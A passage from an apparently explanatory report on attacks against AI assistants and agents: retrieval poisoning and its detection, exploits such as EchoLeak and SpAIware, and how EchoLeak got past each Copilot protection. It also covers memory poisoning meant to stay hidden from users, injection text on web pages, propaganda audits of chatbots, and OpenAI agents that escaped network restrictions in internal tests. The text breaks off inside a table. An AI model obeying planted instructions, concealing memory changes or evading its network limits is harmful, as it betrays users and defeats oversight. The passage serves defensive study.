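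In tests of nine attacks on two question sets, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of texts correctly. It flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate from between 69% and 99% to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds. These are the developers' own results. The method assumes that planted text caused the error and that the user reports it honestly, so it doesn't help when a user believes the forged account number and reports nothing.

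Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, check the retrieved passages before the model answers. Their system, TRACE, measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin with a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with vector *x*ᵢ and the fixed phrase *y*,

influence = ‖ ∂ log *P*(*y* | *x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ ‖

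A large value means a slight change to the token would greatly change that probability. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, joins neighbouring ones into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of *y*. If the same influential tokens appear across the passages again, it raises an alert.

With five passages retrieved per question, the most sensitive setting detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks in nearly all tests. The recurring tokens also revealed the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time on two question sets and more than 70% on HotpotQA. A more balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions.

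That false alarm rate would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions were under attack, the balanced setting would catch about 88 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about 6% of alerts would be real.

TRACE can also flag honest sources as a coordinated attack when they agree with each other. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised false alarms in 39% of the tests on them. Because TRACE looks for phrases that recur in at least three passages, it would probably miss a single planted document like ToxicRAG's. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a firm renting a commercial model doesn't have.

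### A false claim in two summaries

Suppose an anonymous reader comments below the newspaper's article about the supplier's second factory. The reader falsely claims that the supplier has a new owner, who now collects its payments.

A trade newsletter uses an AI tool to summarise the page. The tool merges the article and the comment into one paragraph, which states that the supplier is opening a factory and has a new owner, who now collects its payments. It links the paragraph to the newspaper. A week later, the clerk asks the office assistant for news about the supplier. The assistant finds the newsletter, sees the link and writes, "According to the newspaper, the supplier has a new owner, who now collects its payments."

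The citation now names a reputable newspaper. The link works, the article is about the right company, and the newspaper's signature on it is valid. But the article never mentions a new owner, and only someone who reads it will notice.

| Step | What goes wrong | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper page | An anonymous claim appears beside a signed article | The publisher can mark comments clearly in the page's code and sign only the article |
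| Newsletter's summary | The tool presents the comment as reporting | The editor can require an exact passage for each claim and look for it in the signed article |
| Assistant's summary | The assistant credits the newspaper after reading only the newsletter | The firm can log which pages the assistant opened and have it name those pages |
| Clerk's decision | The clerk trusts the newspaper's name | The clerk can read the article and call the supplier on a number already on file |

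Many readers would skip that last check. Only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. The wrong attribution could therefore make the claim more persuasive than it was in the original comment.

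Tracing would only partly help the firm. If the clerk reported the error, a tool like RAGOrigin could identify the newsletter as the source, since the assistant retrieved that text. It could not show that the newsletter's claim came from a comment. The newsletter's publisher would need to keep a record of what its AI tool had read to show that.

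## Recorded attacks on AI systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments on systems researchers had built or configured themselves. Attacks on products in everyday use leave three kinds of record.

Security researchers demonstrate attacks on real products and report them to the companies concerned. A demonstration proves that an attack got past a product's defences at the time, but not that anyone else used it. Other researchers search the web for text planted to manipulate AI systems. This text shows what whoever planted it wanted a system to do, but seldom whether a system did it. Confirmed harm to a victim shows that an attack worked from start to finish outside a test, but such cases are the hardest to find.

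### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and chat messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that they could steal data through it by sending an employee a single e-mail. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

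The attacker did not need an account at the firm. The e-mail stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval system fetched the e-mail along with internal documents. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one long e-mail with many sections, each presented as a guide to a common subject such as staff leave, and repeated the planted instruction in every section. If a retrieval system cuts long texts into pieces and gives each piece its own vector, such an e-mail has many chances to match a question.

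The instruction was to take the most sensitive information available to Copilot and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Anything that then requested that address would deliver the information. Several protections stood in the way:

| Protection | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The e-mail read like instructions to a human employee and never mentioned AI |
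| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The need for the user to click the link | Copilot's answer contained an image, which a browser loads automatically |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
| References to the sources of an answer | The e-mail asked its reader not to refer to it |

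The employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details in June, and confirmed that the attack had affected no customers. EchoLeak is sometimes described as an attack in the real world. In the title of *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), that phrase refers to the product, since there were no known victims. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open or click anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the e-mail. Ravia gives no figure for how often that happened.

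Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how much damage a flaw could do, so a high score is not evidence that the flaw harmed anyone.

The most important missing safeguard was a limit on where internal data could go once Copilot had read an outside e-mail. Rules like those in FIDES would have marked the whole answer as untrusted because Copilot had read the e-mail, and a policy could then have stopped the answer from loading anything from an outside address. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft instead began stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming content. It also reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's outside communications in some situations.

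These changes closed the route that EchoLeak had used, but others remained. In June 2026, Microsoft gave a critical rating to SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that the security company Varonis had found in Copilot's search feature. The Next Web reported that one click on a link to Microsoft's own website could have let an attacker steal e-mails, calendar entries and files.

Willison (2025) had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products. They are possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three because they make it useful. A fix that blocks one way of sending data out leaves the combination in place.

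### SpAIware

EchoLeak could steal data when a user's question led the AI to retrieve the attacker's e-mail. SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT from the previous year, could steal everything the user typed once it was in place. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how it worked.

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. In one demonstration, the user had ChatGPT's app for Mac computers read a hostile web page. Text on the page made ChatGPT save a note with an instruction to include an image in its replies. The image could be invisible, and its address contained the conversation, so loading it sent the conversation to the attacker. The attack continued in new conversations because the saved note applied there too.

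In April 2023, OpenAI received a report that data could be stolen through images. That December it added a check on whether an address was safe to load, but the check ran in the user's app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same flaw. In May 2024, the researcher behind Embrace The Red reported that web pages could also plant false memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. The researcher demonstrated the complete attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September.

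OpenAI's repair stopped the image from carrying conversations to the attacker, but a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory. In the clerk's case, for example, a hostile page could still plant a note that the supplier had changed banks. Embrace The Red advised users to review their saved memories regularly, although a false account number is harder to spot than a strange instruction.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes SpAIware among eleven attacks on real products, all of which it classes as failures to control where information goes. Another of the eleven targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Text planted in a code file made the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of a command normally used to test a network connection. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could contact an unknown site, but its designers had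 not required approval for this one. They made nearly the same mistake as Microsoft did with the Teams service, by approving something without accounting for everything it could do.

### Four attacks on agents in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. It attributes all four cases to one shared flaw, but the methods had little in common. Semgrep's case involved a poisoned model, and PromptArmor surveyed the connectors that link assistants to other services. An attack through a browser extension exploited ordinary software, and only an attack on an agent's memory was prompt injection in the strict sense.

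The browser attack was on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work inside a user's browser. It has nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, opening Google Docs and changing sales records, which are supposed to start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that another extension could fake the click. Browsers mark clicks that come from software, but Claude for Chrome didn't check for the mark. An extension with access only to Claude's website could therefore reach the user's e-mail. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the attacker exploited the software around the model rather than the model itself.

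The user's settings determined how serious this was. By default, a box appeared asking the user to approve the task. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran straight away. TechRadar gives severity scores of 7.7 for the default setting and 9.6 for the automatic one.

In May, Anthropic had partially repaired an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, which had let other extensions send Claude any instruction. Anthropic restricted them to the fixed set of tasks, which reduced the possible damage. But the change did not limit which extensions could request those tasks, according to the researchers' account in Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). Eight versions later, The Hacker News (2026) examined the code of Claude's extension and confirmed that the flaw remained. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

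The missing safeguard, a check on who had made a request, is standard in ordinary software. Adding it would close this route, but extensions can interfere with agents in other ways and in other products. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes attacks by rogue extensions on the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude.

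The attack on memory began with an e-mail. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper from the same month, studies this type of attack on personal agents, which keep long-term memories and can work in the background. The attacker sends one e-mail and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false note, does not mention it in its reply to the user, and later acts differently because of it.

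An attacker with only one attempt can't learn from failures on the real target, so the researchers built a simulated agent and trained an attacking model against it. They rewarded the model when the simulated agent saved the note and when the agent's reply didn't reveal this. They then used a working e-mail system to build a test of 108 cases, covering both false facts and false preferences.

A false preference might lead the clerk's assistant to recommend one supplier over another. Both advertisers and thieves have an interest in that. In February 2026, Microsoft warned about links that plant recommendations in assistants' memory.

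The missing safeguard here is a rule about what outside text may add to an agent's memory, which OpenAI's repair of SpAIware also left out. An agent could ask the user before saving anything it learned from an e-mail, or it could label the saved note with its source. Either measure would apply however the attacker worded the e-mail. But the user could still approve a plausible falsehood, and asking about every note would lead to the confirmation fatigue that Costa and colleagues describe.

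In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint described how hidden text on a web page could become a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. The work, covered in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, is a threat model, which describes how an attack could happen and doesn't count actual attacks.

### Attack text on the open web

Until recently, most planted text found outside research was fairly harmless. Job applicants hid notes in their CVs asking an AI screener to hire them, and website owners left messages to keep AI programs from copying their pages.

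Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more serious case in December 2025. A scam page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The page's author had labelled some of them by method. An attacker who can't see which methods a filter catches has reason to try many at once, because one success may be enough.

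In early 2026, Unit 42 published a wider study based on the data that its company collects about web pages. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording planted instructions. Some pages used text that was too small to see or had the same colour as the background. Others assembled the text only after the page had loaded, when a security scan might already have finished. Unit 42 sorted the attacks by what their authors wanted:

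| Severity | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Amusement, or keeping AI systems away | Adding a recipe to an answer, repeating a word thousands of times |
| Medium | Biasing a judgement | Rating a job applicant as highly qualified, suppressing bad reviews |
| High | Making money dishonestly | Approving a scam advertisement, promoting a phishing site, starting a payment |
| Critical | Destruction or theft of data | Deleting a database, revealing a company's contacts |

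Unit 42 rated each page by its author's aim because it had little information about which attacks worked. A page with instructions to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no AI system with access to a database ever reads it. In the ad-review case, Unit 42 knew of no such attack confirmed to have succeeded against an ad checker in use. Its statement that attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon is true in that they are attempting it, but the study doesn't establish that the attempts achieved anything.

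Many of these attempts may fail, because most of the planted text relied on simple persuasion, such as claims of special authority or requests to play a character without rules. These are old tricks, and developers have trained recent models against many attacks of this kind. Older and cheaper models may still be vulnerable, and the web pages that Unit 42 collected don't show which models read them.

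Google and Forcepoint published evidence of prompt injection on the web in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, concentrating on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and leaving out social media. Forcepoint examined a few examples more closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that it found ten pieces of attack text on live pages, with aims that included financial fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services.

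Ten examples prove that people are making such attempts, but not how common the attempts are. A search as large as Google's gives a better measure of that, although it covers only public pages. It can't find text planted in e-mails or private documents, which EchoLeak and the July memory attack would have used to reach their victims.

Even an accurate rate of malicious instructions on web pages would not by itself show how often assistants encounter them. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in a million contained such an instruction. A search of 2 billion pages would find 2,000 of them. An assistant that read 200 random pages a day would encounter one about every 14 years, but 10,000 such assistants would together encounter two a day. Assistants also don't pick pages at random, so an attacker who gets a page to the top of the search results for one supplier's name could reach most of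 the assistants that look that supplier up.

Researchers also have to judge what each piece of text is for. Unit 42's article opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. A program that counted every instruction addressed to an AI system would include that request along with the scams, jokes and notices against copying.

Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani points out that the impact of an attack depends on what the AI system is allowed to do, and he considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise. That is reasonable for attacks that trigger actions, but he underrates the risk of false content, such as a wrong account number in a summary.

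### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have started selling each other tools for prompt injection. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements for these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate e-mails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions.

Proofpoint, which sells e-mail security, examined several samples, including a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement that contained an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. Antivirus programs found nothing wrong with the file because it contained no harmful code. The attack may not work, though. Proofpoint considered it debatable whether an AI agent would process the part of the file containing the instruction.

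The calendar tool exploits the way some calendars add invitations before anyone accepts them. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the planted text without the user doing anything. The sample contained an instruction for the assistant to upload data to a location the attacker controlled and then delete that instruction, which would remove evidence of the attack.

These tools make it easier for people with little skill to try prompt injection. Their existence doesn't show that buyers succeed, and an advertisement on a criminal forum is not a reliable description of a product. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental. In November, Underhill noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using the techniques widely.

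Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to switch to a less certain method while their ordinary attacks on people still work well. They already use language models widely to write and scale up those attacks. If this explanation is right, attacks on AI systems could rise quickly once enough firms give assistants access to money and files, even if the attacks become no more sophisticated.

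### Looking for confirmed harm

Microsoft found no victims of EchoLeak, Unit 42 knew of no ad checker that the scam page had fooled, and Proofpoint could not show that the criminal tools were widely used. Security companies profit when customers worry about attacks. Ravia's article on EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's protection, and Unit 42's recommends products from Palo Alto Networks. Their warnings deserve some caution, but their admissions that they had not confirmed any harm are more credible because they go against the companies' commercial interest.

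The companies whose products had the flaws, by contrast, have an interest in playing them down. Microsoft said that nobody had used EchoLeak against its customers. That may well be correct, and Microsoft was in the best position to check, but outsiders cannot verify it.

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. EchoLeak was designed to leave no reference to the attacker's e-mail in Copilot's answer. A similar attack, ShadowLeak, used an e-mail with hidden text to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find private information in a Gmail account and send it to the attacker. It succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the data left from the servers running the research agent, so the user's browser and the employer's network monitoring might have recorded nothing. False content leaves even fewer traces.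 A firm that pays a forged invoice may record it as ordinary fraud and never learn that an AI assistant supplied the account number.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence against large, obvious attacks than against small ones. If criminals had emptied thousands of bank accounts through AI assistants, banks and customers would probably have noticed, but a few document thefts could easily have gone undetected.

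Agents have also done real damage without any planted text. During internal tests that OpenAI ran with some safeguards reduced, its agents got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that agents can cause harm outside a test environment, but it shouldn't count as prompt injection.

Underhill advises firms to record which outside content their AI agents read and which tools the agents call. When researchers publish a new attack, a firm with such records can check whether its assistant read a similar e-mail and then contacted an unfamiliar address. If the assistant runs on a provider's servers, as Deep Research does, the firm needs the provider to keep those records and share them.

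## Audits of what chatbots repeat from planted sources

A chatbot may repeat a false claim without leaving anything unusual in a firm's logs, but researchers can check its answers. They collect false claims that a government or company has spread online, ask several chatbots about them, and count how many answers repeat the claims. In 2025 and 2026, such audits of Russian propaganda reported repetition rates from 5% to about 70%.

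### The Pravda network

The dispute began with Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It writes hardly anything itself and mostly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, along with state media articles, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counted 136,000 mentions of the state news agency TASS as a source and 54,000 of the broadcaster RT.

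Few people seem to read the result. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network targeted chatbots rather than people, and warned of "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it.

A month later, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, stated as fact that the network targets AI systems. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that one propagandist hoped for this effect. The low readership is weaker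 evidence of a plan, because a site that copies articles automatically costs little to run and may simply have failed to find readers.

### NewsGuard's 33% and the re-test's 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. They prompted each chatbot three times about each claim, with an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone with bad intentions. According to UNITED24 Media, 56 of the 450 responses contained links to Pravda articles. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that 33.55% of responses repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no answer.

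Of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no link to Pravda. The network copies its material, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claim from TASS or a Telegram channel.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller test from April 2025, for which the researchers published their questions. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, including one about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. Three were about well-known claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

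Only 21 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. Links to Pravda appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links. The number of links is therefore a poor measure of how often a chatbot is wrong.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. Their own test had only 13 questions, so one unusual question could noticeably change the overall rate, even though each was asked 32 times.

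### Later audits

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later ISD investigation, counted answers that cited Russian state media or sites linked to the Russian state, whether or not the answers were accurate. The questions covered five topics, including peace talks and refugees. Only two of the cited links came from Pravda.

Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) reports that 16.6% of answers served the operation's purpose and another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source.

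NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of how chatbots responded to 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots got a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?") about each falsehood. An answer succeeded only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

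*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested chatbots only on data voids, which are topics with little or no coverage in reliable sources. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro aimed for a larger scale, using software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and to score the answers.

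| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions and answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 15 claims in three wordings, 450 answers | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 15 questions in five languages, 300 answers | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
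| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 answers | Serving the operation's purpose | 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 claims in two wordings, 180 answers | Failing to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 128 scored answers from each | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

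*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, used a still broader measure. It counted citations of media aligned with foreign states in answers about international conflicts, and the rate was 57%, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer that cites a state broadcaster for what its government said would add to that rate even if the answer was accurate.

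### Why the rates differ

The wording of a question can double how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. In the ISD test, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited them, compared with 18% for biased questions, such as why Ukraine was refusing to end the war, and 24% when the supposed user was a journalist demanding evidence for a fixed view. An average over all three wordings therefore overstates how often someone asking a neutral question would see these sources.

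The choice of topic matters even more. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to the obscure ones. Greene and Shapiro also found lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions built from propaganda.

GDI's results depend heavily on how answers are scored. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the Russian defence ministry's claim, but said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counted this as repeating the claim. Among answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral Large's presented it as true. That is about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for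 Mistral, well below the headline figure of 70%.

A warning can also come too late in a chatbot's answer to help. When Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing. NPR did not count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before reaching the warning.

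Refusals also lower the rate. NewsGuard's 33% would have been 41% if it had excluded them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's regular tests on news topics, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots stopped refusing such questions and added web search, so part of the rise may come from chatbots answering more often rather than from more planted material.

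These differences mean that a low average and a high rate on obscure topics can both be right. Let *v* be the share of questions that fall in data voids, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rates of false answers inside and outside them. The overall rate is

*v* · *r*₁ + (1 − *v*) · *r*₂

Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 30% of questions in data voids and 2% of the rest. If one question in 20 falls in a void, the overall error rate is 3.4%, but an audit limited to voids would give a rate of 30%. None of these audits measured how often real users ask about such topics. Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to general questions about Ukraine, and GDI's is more relevant to someone checking an obscure claim, such as the clerk who looks up a small supplier's bank details.

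Alternatives to chatbots also repeat propaganda. NPR ran its questions through ordinary search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots let falsehoods go unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

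Old questions can also stop being a fair test, because a company can fix the published examples without fixing the weakness behind them. In November 2025, a quick check described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot now rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, those questions no longer produced an AI summary.

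### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good sources

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, links to it would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only in answers to narrow questions, so the researchers attribute them to data voids, which are subjects that no reliable source covers. On these subjects, a chatbot with web search uses whatever it finds. They add that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while a campaign aimed at data voids would choose its topics more carefully.

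The evidence is also consistent with successful seeding. A lack of good sources explains why a false page gets into the answer, but somebody still had to publish the page. Planted pages have the least competition in a data void, so they should have the most influence there even if attackers publish large numbers of them on every subject. An attacker can also create a void by inventing an event, since no newspaper will have reported it.

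Leaked documents have since strengthened the case that some Russian operators target AI systems. beSpacific's *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* carries an extract from Bloomberg's report on 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. A project for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages and a plan to "train" six AI platforms on them, according to RBC-Ukraine. Most of the files lack the firm's logo, but the disinformation scholar Thomas Rid assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

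The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* points out that the re-test by Alyukov and colleagues came fourteen months before the leak. The leak is evidence of intent but does not show that any chatbot's answers changed. Propaganda contractors also have a reason to exaggerate what they can do, because it helps them win budgets. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* similarly objects that although chatbots in the Demos report went along with made-up stories about one time in six, this doesn't prove that anyone built the websites to fool AI. Demos found that 98% of the pages it audited let AI companies' programs copy their text without limit, but a site with no plan to influence AI can do that just by not blocking those programs.

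An experiment could separate the effects of planted text from those of a lack of good sources. Researchers would invent a set of equally obscure claims, publish supporting pages for a random half of them, and publish reliable corrections for half of each group. If chatbots were wrong equally often with and without the supporting pages, the planted text would not be the cause. If they were wrong only when there were supporting pages and no correction, both planted text and a lack of good sources would be necessary for the error.

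Existing evidence covers parts of this experiment. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, from 10 without the list to 13 with it, but GDI considers these numbers too small to show any effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims. NPR also cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is consistent with both factors mattering.

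### Invented products and paid placement

Tests with an invented product give clearer evidence of cause, because nobody could have written about the product before the test. The Cipher Brief describes an investigation by Chinese state television into the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that didn't exist. Researchers used a commercial tool called Liqing to publish large numbers of fake reviews and rankings online. Within hours, chatbots recommended the tracker, and some still did a day after the fraud became public. This test put the false text on the live web, whereas Zhang and colleagues had altered search results before they reached research agents.

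The test shows that planted text can quickly change answers when nothing contradicts it, but not how well the same tool would work for a product in a crowded market with thousands of genuine reviews.

Liqing and similar tools are sold openly in China, at about $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider told Chinese state media that it had more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three recommendations on any AI platform. No independent measurement supports this sales claim.

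The wider business of making content more likely to appear in AI answers is known as generative engine optimisation. Much of it resembles ordinary search marketing, and it includes publishing clear, accurate product pages. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and cites a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. A supplier's competitors, or a thief with a forged payment page, could use the same techniques without the expertise of a state propaganda agency.

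### Training data and live search

The speed of the Apollo-9 test suggests that the chatbots used live search, since a company can't retrain them within hours. The same reasoning applies to Volnoye. Russian state media reported its capture on 19 July 2026, and Mistral described it as a fact "as of August 2026". For older claims, such as many of NewsGuard's, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned the falsehood in training or found it in a search. Researchers could check by asking the same model the same question with search switched off, but the audits of finished chatbots mostly tested the model and search together.

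The best evidence on training data concerns state media in general rather than Pravda. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to Princeton SPIA (2026), but the finding is a correlation, and those languages could differ in other ways.

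The researchers therefore looked more closely at China. They explain in Good Authority that content from the Chinese state was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set built from web pages. They also found that commercial models could reproduce phrases from state media. This influence need not be deliberate, because a government that controls most of the news in a language also supplies much of the text from which models learn that language.

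Pravda's 3.6 million articles could reach training data directly or through sites that cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda pages as sources. The articles' effect on a finished model's opinions is less certain. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted comments, post-training removed most of the shift the comments had caused in a larger model's preferences.

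Developers can also block known sites. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the model's training data. But blocking a domain doesn't catch copies of its articles on other sites. In the ISD test, ChatGPT responded to questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished.

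## AI-assisted attackers and defenders, in simulated networks and in the field

All the attacks described so far targeted AI systems or their users. Attackers also use AI against ordinary computers, and defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses first. Which side succeeds affects the clerk's assistant too, because a rule that limits payments to the firm's supplier list doesn't protect the firm if an intruder can edit the list.

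### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

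AISI had deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find one that the designers had overlooked.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
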